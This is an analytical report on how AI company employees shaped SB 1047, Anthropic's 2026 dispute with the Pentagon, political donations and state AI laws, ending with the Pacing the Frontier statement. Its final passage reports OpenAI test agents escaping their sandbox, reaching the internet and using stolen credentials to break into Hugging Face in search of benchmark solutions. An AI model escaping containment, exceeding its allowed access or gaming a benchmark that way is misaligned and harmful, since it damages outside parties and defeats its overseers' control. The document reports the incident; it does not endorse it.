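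The Right to Warn letter has a better claim to have influenced the bill, though only 13 people signed it and it did not ask for legislation. The committee's analysis of SB 1047, dated two weeks after that letter, opens with three paragraphs quoted from it and records Wiener's promise to expand the bill's whistleblower protections. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told The Markup that she had helped add protections because industry insiders felt muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. News reports about OpenAI's exit agreements had exposed the same problem in May, so the protections cannot be credited to the letter alone.

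Legislators received the June letter while they were still writing the bill, and they could fill the gap it described with a few paragraphs. Google, Meta and Microsoft had said little about whistleblowers in their long letters against SB 1047, so legislators could protect whistleblowers with little opposition. The September letter went to the governor after the bill's text was final, and its signers asked him to approve the bill over the objections of much of the industry and senior members of his own party.

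## Google and OpenAI staff in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human's authorisation. Nearly 1,000 employees of its rivals Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse as well. Google and OpenAI could do this on their own, whereas the employees who backed California's SB 1047 in 2024 had needed the governor to sign it. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, and Google had one by 1 May. Staff from both companies also supported Anthropic in court, where it won one case and lost another.

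### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The usage policy for the national security version allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not object at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

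That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction for a new deployment. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

On surveillance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could remove the objection to weapons, but they would probably strengthen the objection to surveillance unless Congress changed the law.

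Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. If the Pentagon broke the terms, Anthropic might never have found out. The contract's wording was therefore almost the only protection Anthropic could negotiate.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon was thus treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential, a contradiction that Judge Rita Lin later held against the government. On Thursday Amodei announced that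 the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

On Friday Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to a memo described by Engadget. He also told CNBC that he did not think the Pentagon should be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act. At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. Within hours OpenAI had its own Pentagon deal, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

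Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating when Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, sent Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here". The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes no e-mails after that day.

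Anthropic's researchers influenced these talks mainly through their test results. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. The court's account of the negotiations mentions no ultimatum from Anthropic's staff. Their views may still have limited what Amodei could concede. Anthropic maintained that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose, and many researchers presumably joined for that purpose.

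A message from Amodei to Anthropic's staff may have damaged the talks more than any pressure from the staff did. On 27 February he wrote that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was lies. The news site The Information published the message on 4 March, the day of Michael's hopeful e-mail, and the government later cited it in court as a reason for distrust. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the leak hurt the chances of a settlement. The Pentagon had already signed the designation by then.

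### What a supply chain risk designation does

Congress created this power in 2010 to protect military computer systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The Pentagon can exclude a designated company from supplying such systems, directly or as a subcontractor, but only after determining in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

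The law does not let the Pentagon stop other agencies from buying Anthropic's products, or stop military contractors from using them in unrelated work. But Hegseth's announcement forbade contractors any commercial activity with the company. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer conceded that this ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The government had never before designated an American company.

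Anthropic lost three deals worth more than $180 million over the dispute just before they closed, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Its chief financial officer estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions to several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Managers at Google and OpenAI could see that doing what their staff asked might cost them business too.

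### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" opened with the government's threats against Anthropic, as quoted in The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands*. It then accused the Pentagon of playing Google and OpenAI off against each other, a tactic that would work only while neither knew where the other stood. The signers asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to continue refusing the two uses. A public list of names from both companies would at least show the staff where their counterparts stood.

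This reasoning is sound under certain conditions. Suppose that accepting the Pentagon's terms brings a company revenue and goodwill worth *V*, but does harm *C* to its staffing, reputation and principles. If a company refuses and a rival accepts, the company also loses *L*, because the rival gains business and influence at its expense. A company that expects its rivals to refuse will also refuse if *C* is greater than *V*. If it expects a rival to accept, it will refuse only if *C* is greater than *V* + *L*. Learning that its rivals will refuse therefore changes its decision only when *C* is between *V* and *V* + *L*.

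The government's threats made refusing riskier, because a company now risked punishment whatever its rivals did. A joint refusal might have reduced that risk, since blacklisting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together would have left the Pentagon with far fewer of the best models to choose from. But xAI had agreed to do classified work earlier that week, so the Pentagon already had one supplier outside the three.

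Not knowing the others' positions does not seem to have been the main problem either. By Friday afternoon, Anthropic had publicly refused and Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, but OpenAI still made its deal that day. Employees could use the letter to show that they agreed with each other, but not to commit the people who negotiated the contracts.

The letter had 223 signatures on Friday 27 February (Lee, 2026) and more than 360 as that afternoon's deadline approached (Silberling, 2026). It had 666 a day later, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost 1,000. The table shows the split between the companies where reporters gave one.

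| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, 5:30 p.m. Pacific time | over 160 | over 40 | Axios |
| 27 February | 176 | 47 | Lee |
| 27 February, before the deadline | over 300 | over 60 | Silberling |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
| 2 March, morning | 691 | 96 | The New American |

Between 28 February and 2 March the number of Google signers rose by 21%, but OpenAI gained only three. OpenAI had just made its deal, so a request to "continue to refuse" no longer fitted the company's position, and signing meant criticising a decision management had already taken. Most OpenAI employees willing to sign may also have done so by 28 February.

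Only a small share of employees at either company signed. Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, by Lee's figure, so its 691 signers were about 0.4%. Axios put OpenAI's workforce at under 10,000, so its 96 signers were roughly 1% or more. The 2018 letter against Project Maven had nearly six times as many signatures from Google as this letter had on 2 March. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Maven letter collected names for longer and most Google employees do not work on AI models. Even so, Google's management had less reason to fear a widespread staff revolt than in 2018.

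### Other letters from staff

More than 100 Google employees who worked on AI wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. They wanted Google to rule out using its Gemini models for surveillance of American citizens or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. Each signature on this letter may have counted for more than one on the public letter, because the signers worked on the AI that the Pentagon wanted to buy and wrote to a senior figure who was likely to agree.

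On 27 February, members of the Alphabet Workers Union (Alphabet is Google's parent company) and of activist groups including No Tech for Apartheid and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published their own open letter on the dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. No Tech for Apartheid had organised the Project Nimbus protests.

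After the designation, technology founders, engineers and investors drafted *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress* (the Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War). They argued that the government should not retaliate against a company for declining to change a contract. A post promoting the letter said that signatures from people at leading AI companies other than Anthropic would be especially valuable. MeriTalk, reporting on what appears to be the same letter, listed OpenAI, IBM and Slack among the signers' employers. Unlike Anthropic's own staff, employees of its competitors were defending a company whose exclusion might bring their employers more business.

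### OpenAI's contract and Kalinowski's resignation

OpenAI released some of the contract's language in February, and lawyers soon criticised it. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) summarises their objections in a letter to other AI suppliers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology concluded on 2 March that the published language on autonomous weapons did not constrain the Pentagon. The terms on domestic surveillance relied on generalities and undefined qualifications. Jessica Tillipman, another critic, wrote that the government could "drive a truck through" them.

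By 3 March OpenAI had said it was amending the contract. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology responded the same day that it was still concerned.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal autonomy without human authorisation, were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She was objecting partly to haste, as OpenAI had settled in hours a question that Anthropic and the Pentagon had been discussing for months. Her departure embarrassed the company but did not threaten its work, as the mass threat to quit in November 2023 had.

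### The employees' brief and the courts

Anthropic sued the government on Monday 9 March, in California and in Washington. A few hours later, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity. The California court counted 37 signers in March and 38 in a version of the brief it cited in August.

In their brief, the signers called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government* (2026). They warned that punishing a leading AI company would harm American competitiveness in AI and beyond (Zeff, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*, 2026). They also argued that it would discourage the people who best understand AI from openly debating its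 risks.

Signing the brief conflicted less with an employer's interests than signing the February letter, which asked Google and OpenAI to give up military revenue. The brief asked a court to stop the government from punishing AI companies for what they say, a protection Google or OpenAI could also need. That may be why someone as senior as Dean was willing to sign it.

Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and issued a final ruling against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude.

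Lin cited the employees' brief in both rulings but did not depend on it. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. Lin cited the brief to support the second point, which the government did not dispute. In March she also cited it, alongside briefs from military leaders and small software developers, as evidence that the measures harmed the public interest. She had already written that a likely breach of the Constitution weighed heavily in Anthropic's favour.

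Lin based her decision mainly on the government's own statements. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric when they announced the measures, and Michael had complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the memo, he wrote in an e-mail that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which made it hard to believe that he considered Anthropic a saboteur. The employees' technical knowledge was of limited use to Lin because she had said at the outset that the safety of AI in weapons was not for her court to decide.

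In the Washington case, which concerned a second designation under a different law, the federal appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought that the law applied to the company's actions regardless of its motives. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

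The majority's reasoning partly supports the employees' warning about the wider industry. If a company can become a supply chain risk by building in restrictions, whatever its motives, the Pentagon could in principle use the same argument against OpenAI and Google. Both companies also train their models to refuse certain requests.

### Who should decide what the military may do

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a use of AI, but neither voters nor soldiers have a say in a company's usage policy. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits, which no commander would want to do in the middle of an operation.

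Several of the dissenters' arguments answer the objection that a supplier should not have a veto. The letter to the Department of War and Congress said that when two parties cannot agree on terms, they normally part ways and the buyer goes to a competitor. A supplier that declines a sale has no veto if others will sell. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth had said that it had many to choose from. "Any lawful use" also offers little protection where the law has not caught up with the technology. Kalinowski wanted judges to oversee surveillance, which would be a public check on the government rather than a corporate one.

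The argument that the Pentagon can simply buy elsewhere would have been weaker if "We Will Not Be Divided" had succeeded. If every company with a leading model had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon could not have bought a leading model for those uses, and a few companies would in effect have set military policy. The signers could reply that the refusals would cover only two uses and that Congress could still pass a law, but the government's objection would still have been strongest if every company had refused.

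The government had a strong case for choosing a different supplier but a weak one for punishing Anthropic. Elected officials are entitled to insist on terms they consider necessary, but they could have done so without threatening Anthropic's business with other customers. The security argument is also hard to accept because the National Security Agency later began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in April, according to news reports that Lin cites.

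### Google's agreement and what the staff changed

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to use their AI on classified networks for "any lawful use". Officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites. The February letter had described this tactic, and Google's employees had asked their managers two months earlier not to give in to it.

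Google had dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance a year before the letter, so its employees could not accuse management of breaking its own rules and had to ask for new ones.

Neither Google nor the Pentagon had published the contract by early July, so it may contain undisclosed limits. In a letter dated 6 July, Warren asked Google and six other suppliers for copies of their agreements. She also asked whether a company could stop a use that its safety researchers thought had crossed a red line. On the public evidence, though, Google accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused and that the staff had asked Google to resist.

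The staff are more likely to have influenced OpenAI. Altman made his promise about red lines to his own employees, dozens of whom had already signed the letter, and OpenAI was amending its contract within days of signing it. Staff pressure probably contributed to both, but lawyers were criticising the contract at the same time and were more specific about what was wrong with the wording. The amendments did not satisfy the group that had analysed the original text most closely.

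The employees therefore seem to have changed how the companies presented their contracts more than what the contracts allowed. After February, OpenAI had to explain how it would respect the two limits if it wanted to sell to the Pentagon. The gain is modest because a company can publicly endorse a limit and still sign a contract that lets the government decide what the limit covers. The February letter made this easier by naming the two forbidden uses but not the contract language needed to rule them out. A demand that the contract itself prohibit both uses, even where the law allows them, would have been harder to satisfy with a public statement.

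## Staff opposition to their employers' lobbying and political money

In early 2026, Google and OpenAI employees tried to influence what their companies sold to the military. Some OpenAI employees also disliked how the company and its president, Greg Brockman, were trying to shape AI law. Brockman had helped fund a super PAC that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Employees questioned their executives about it and gave money to Bores's side. Bores lost, but OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the super PAC, Brockman dropped a planned further gift of $25 million, and the company began to support stricter state laws. At Anthropic, staff and management gave to the same side. When Anthropic circulated a federal bill that many safety advocates considered too weak, the public criticism came from outside the company.

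### Leading the Future and the campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised backing. Its leaders were Zac Moffatt, who had worked for the Republican Mitt Romney, and Josh Vlasto, who had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. They planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Fortune (2025). The group says it supports federal rules on AI and opposes policies that would stifle innovation. In 2025, it and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal pre-emption, which means replacing state laws with a federal one.

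The super PAC had raised $75.8 million by the end of June 2026, nearly all of it from a few people. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million, half of what they had pledged, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each. Brockman told WIRED that he wanted to support politicians who backed AI even though it was unpopular, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

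Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, ran in a congressional primary in June 2026. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against him, while groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million for him. He narrowly lost even though his supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, so money alone did not decide the race, although the attacks may have made the difference in such a close contest. Leading the Future had meanwhile endorsed the RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, and this makes it harder to say what it gained by defeating him.

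### The questions in May and the statement of 1 June

In May, OpenAI employees met the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, and pressed him to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future. One employee described the meeting as tense, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Employees were also disappointed that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. On 28 May, Build American AI criticised part of a stricter Illinois bill, and this drew new attention to Brockman's gifts, according to Gizmodo.

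OpenAI answered on 1 June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company wrote that it had never given money to a super PAC or a candidate, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations". It also criticised astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a popular one.

Several employees welcomed the statement. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said employees could now show congressional staff a company document stating that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. This was useful because a legislator could easily have assumed that a group funded by OpenAI's president was working for the company.

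The statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, or that people in AI policy circles believed he had picked Vlasto to help run it. Neither organisation denied this when Transformer asked. The statement also left out that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer by text message on 3 May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave anything. Leamer may have been treating Brockman's money as OpenAI's, which is the confusion the employees were worried about.

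The employees got a clarification, but it did not affect the $25 million that Leading the Future already had. Bores lost later that month.

### What the staff gave

Employees of three frontier AI companies also gave their own money. The table shows totals that Mission Local took from federal filings for January 2025 to June 2026, with the number of donors in brackets. A dash means Mission Local gives no figure, and the last row is calculated from the others.

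| Recipient | OpenAI staff | Anthropic staff | Google DeepMind staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores's campaign | $86,000 (16) | $254,000 (45) | – |
| Scott Wiener's campaign | $93,000 (17) | $200,000 (34) | $19,000 (4) |
| Guardrails Alliance | $205,000 (2) | – | – |
| Dream NYC | $200,000 (1) | $790,000 (1) | – |
| Public First | – | $2.2 million (5) | $250,000 (1) |
| Total | $584,000 | $3.4 million | $269,000 |

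Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047 and SB 53, was running for Congress in San Francisco. The other three recipients are super PACs. Dream NYC supported Bores, and Public First supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. The Anthropic figures exclude the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave Public First $1 million.

Guardrails Alliance was the recipient most directly opposed to Brockman, since its founders set it up partly to counter his network. The two OpenAI employees had supplied more than a quarter of the roughly $742,000 it had raised by the end of June. The group spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores. In mid-July WIRED reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000, including gifts not yet in filings.

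The Brockmans' $25 million was about 43 times what OpenAI's staff gave to all five recipients, and almost six times what the staff of the three companies gave combined. The couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, which is why some reports put their gifts at $50 million.

OpenAI's total also depends heavily on Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who gave more than two thirds of it, with $200,000 each to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC. He told WIRED that his four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. His gifts are good evidence of how strongly he believes this, but little evidence of what his colleagues think. Far more OpenAI employees signed the February letter on military AI than gave money to Bores.

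Staff money could not have paid for most of the campaign for Bores either. The employees in the table gave the three super PACs about $3.6 million, less than a fifth of the $19 million that groups spent supporting him. Much of the rest probably came from organisations linked to Public First Action, a nonprofit that had received $20 million from Anthropic itself, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). OpenAI's dissenters were thus on the same side as their employer's main rival. The gifts from Anthropic's staff do not show that they were willing to oppose their employer, because the company was on that side too.

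### How a gift differs from a signature

Signers of an open letter can often stay anonymous, but candidates and super PACs have to disclose the names and employers of all but their smallest donors. Anyone at OpenAI could look up which colleagues had donated to oppose candidates backed by the company's president. A donor who wants secrecy can give to a nonprofit such as Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

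The regulator also sets when political gifts are disclosed, whereas organisers of a letter can publish it when it will have the most effect. WIRED's report on the Guardrails Alliance gifts appeared weeks after Bores had lost.

Donating shows more commitment than signing a letter because it costs money. But each person can sign a letter only once, and Brockman's signature would count for no more than an engineer's. The law caps direct donations to candidates but not to super PACs, so wealthy donors can outspend everyone else there. Even among the staff, only people with valuable shares or very high salaries can afford to give $200,000.

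The employees probably gained more from the publicity than from what their donations paid for. Fearn suggested that their job titles might matter more than the amounts they gave. The donations made news because people who study AI risk were giving money to oppose their own company's president. An open letter would have given the press much the same story at no cost to the employees.

OpenAI did not stop them. It said on 1 June that employees may donate in their personal capacities, and that they speak only for themselves when they do. OpenAI was using this principle to distance itself from Brockman's gifts, so it could hardly refuse his critics the same freedom.

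### Brockman's second $25 million

On 30 September 2026 The New York Times reported that Brockman had no plans to give the second half of his pledge. He wrote in an internal message that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for people there, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*.

This is the best evidence that staff affected the election money, since Brockman himself gave their reaction as his reason. It isn't conclusive, because he was writing to employees and had reason to tell them he had listened. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar credited progressives, who had worked to make the group's money toxic to candidates. Meta also retreated that summer, taking back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections and calling the refunds "adjustments", according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political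 Power Play Takes A Turn*. No staff revolt over the money is known at Meta, so the growing unpopularity of AI spending in politics could also explain much of what Brockman did.

If staff pressure accounted for even a tenth of Brockman's decision, it kept $2.5 million from Leading the Future, more than four times what OpenAI employees gave to the other side. But the decision came only five weeks before the election, after Brockman had already given the first $25 million.

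### Who changed OpenAI's position on state laws

Within weeks of the employees' complaints about the Illinois liability bill, OpenAI dropped its support for that bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger one that requires transparency from developers. It later gave last-minute support to a California bill on independent auditing. Researchers and other employees said they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*).

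OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that what it sees in its own technology and the pace of its progress "ultimately drives our policy positions."

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the researchers see the technology advance and report on it to management. OpenAI's explanation fits the California bill better than the Illinois one. By the time the company backed California's auditing bill, its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which made the case for outside checks much stronger. The switch in Illinois came before that incident. More capable models might be a reason to want stricter safety rules, but they don't explain why the company supported a shield against liability shortly before the switch.

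Lehane offered a third reason, a strategy he called "reverse federalism", which would use the laws of Illinois, New York and California as the model for a federal one. A company with this plan would support similar laws in several states and oppose any that went further. OpenAI did something close to this in Massachusetts. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, it recommended a requirement like the one in Illinois and objected to the wording of an AI safety bill that Anthropic supported.

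OpenAI's staff most likely influenced when the company changed its position on the Illinois bill, and perhaps how much. They had complained about the bill, and the company needed to keep them. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain top researchers. But Curi's sources also said that executives across the industry had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape the rules instead of blocking them. That would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction even without staff pressure.

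### The complaint that staff make companies unreliable

Some policymakers in Washington dislike the researchers' influence. They told Curi that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. One person close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. Curi also reported that researchers had complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, although the court's account of those talks mentions no ultimatum from researchers.

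The complaint has some merit. Officials will concede less to a company if they expect its employees to overturn the deal a month later. Legislators may also discount a company's technical advice if its position seems to depend on the mood of its staff.

But a company can be consistently wrong, so OpenAI's change of position in Illinois is a failure of consistency only if its first position was worth keeping. The critics were anonymous, and the one closest to the White House was speaking for an administration that mostly opposes binding rules. A White House official disagreed with them, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to the voluntary accord it had signed with the president that week. OpenAI also set limits of its own when it dismissed three safety researchers the day before Curi's article appeared.

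### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have required developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, admit independent evaluators and maintain strong security. It would also have created a new federal power to stop a dangerous model, including one that a company used only internally. The secretary of commerce would have had to petition a single federal court in Washington and show that:

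- the risk was foreseeable and imminent;
- the possible harm exceeded SB 53's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage;
- it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control;
- no less restrictive measure would work.

The judge would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider the harm an order would do to the developer and its users. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, explained that an order would have lapsed after 45 days and that renewing it would have required proving the whole case again.

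The draft would also have pre-empted state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Another clause listed the power of states to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Nothing in the draft connected this clause to the part that pre-empted state law, so as written the states would have kept that power. Wiblin could see no reason for the clause unless Anthropic meant to take that power away.

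Critics compared Anthropic's draft AI safety bill with the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Companies could therefore choose the least demanding evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft had made him "viscerally angry". Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model even harder to block.

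Bores complained that the draft was weaker than the framework Anthropic had published in June. At the time, the company asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported a milder reaction from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, though he agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, instead warned that the draft could cover much of Silicon Valley and harm startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

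Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded on 18 October. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that Anthropic had turned its June framework into legislative language because congressional offices had asked to see it, and that it had taken the damage thresholds from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and compared the court procedure with the one for urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace cases, a judge can order an immediate stop before hearing the other side.

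Anthropic had reason to fear abuse. The Trump administration had tried to cut it off from government business in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. These actions could justify strict limits on the commerce secretary, but not taking powers away from the states. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that one federal official could not block action against a dangerous model. That would have addressed the critics' main worry while still requiring a judge to approve every order.

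Cimino promised to revise the pre-emption wording so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said Anthropic would reconsider the thresholds and look for ways to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. In a later reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

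The prominent public critics of the draft were advocates, lawyers, writers and politicians, and press coverage named no current Anthropic employee among them. Employees may have objected privately. Wiblin urged them to speak up but also observed that Anthropic had promoted the bill in a way that made it hard for insiders to object. Fear probably doesn't fully explain the lack of public criticism from staff, since several employees had publicly endorsed a departing colleague's criticism of the company's safety practices in September. Staff may have trusted their policy team more than OpenAI's staff trusted theirs, or considered the draft a reasonable compromise. Cimino also promised revisions within two days of the leak, before staff had much time to organise.

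On 30 November Amodei went further, proposing that federal law set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). By then Democrats had won majorities in both houses of Congress, as Lau and colleagues reported. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, had called for the same approach to state law on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Regardless of its employees' views, Anthropic's October version would have had little chance in the new Congress.

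## Pacing the Frontier: what it asked for and who signed

On 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing frontier AI development, in case the world needs them. It had 1,134 signers when it appeared, about ten times as many as the 2024 letter for California's SB 1047. They included hundreds of OpenAI employees, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief executive, and staff from Google and Meta. OpenAI's employees had spent that spring disagreeing with their managers about lobbying and campaign money, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so most signers were not contradicting their employers.

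### The setting in July 2026

By that summer the leading companies expected AI systems to do much of their research soon. On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. Anthropic also became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). SmarterX reported that OpenAI's internal target was for AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research by 2028. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models designs the next and progress would no longer depend on how fast people can work.

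On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse requests, which is normal in such tests, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

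The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied software packages to their closed test environment. They used it to gain wider access until they reached a machine connected to the internet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they then concluded that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and broke in with stolen credentials and further exploits. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reports that they also targeted another company, Modal Labs, and that the attack lasted four days.

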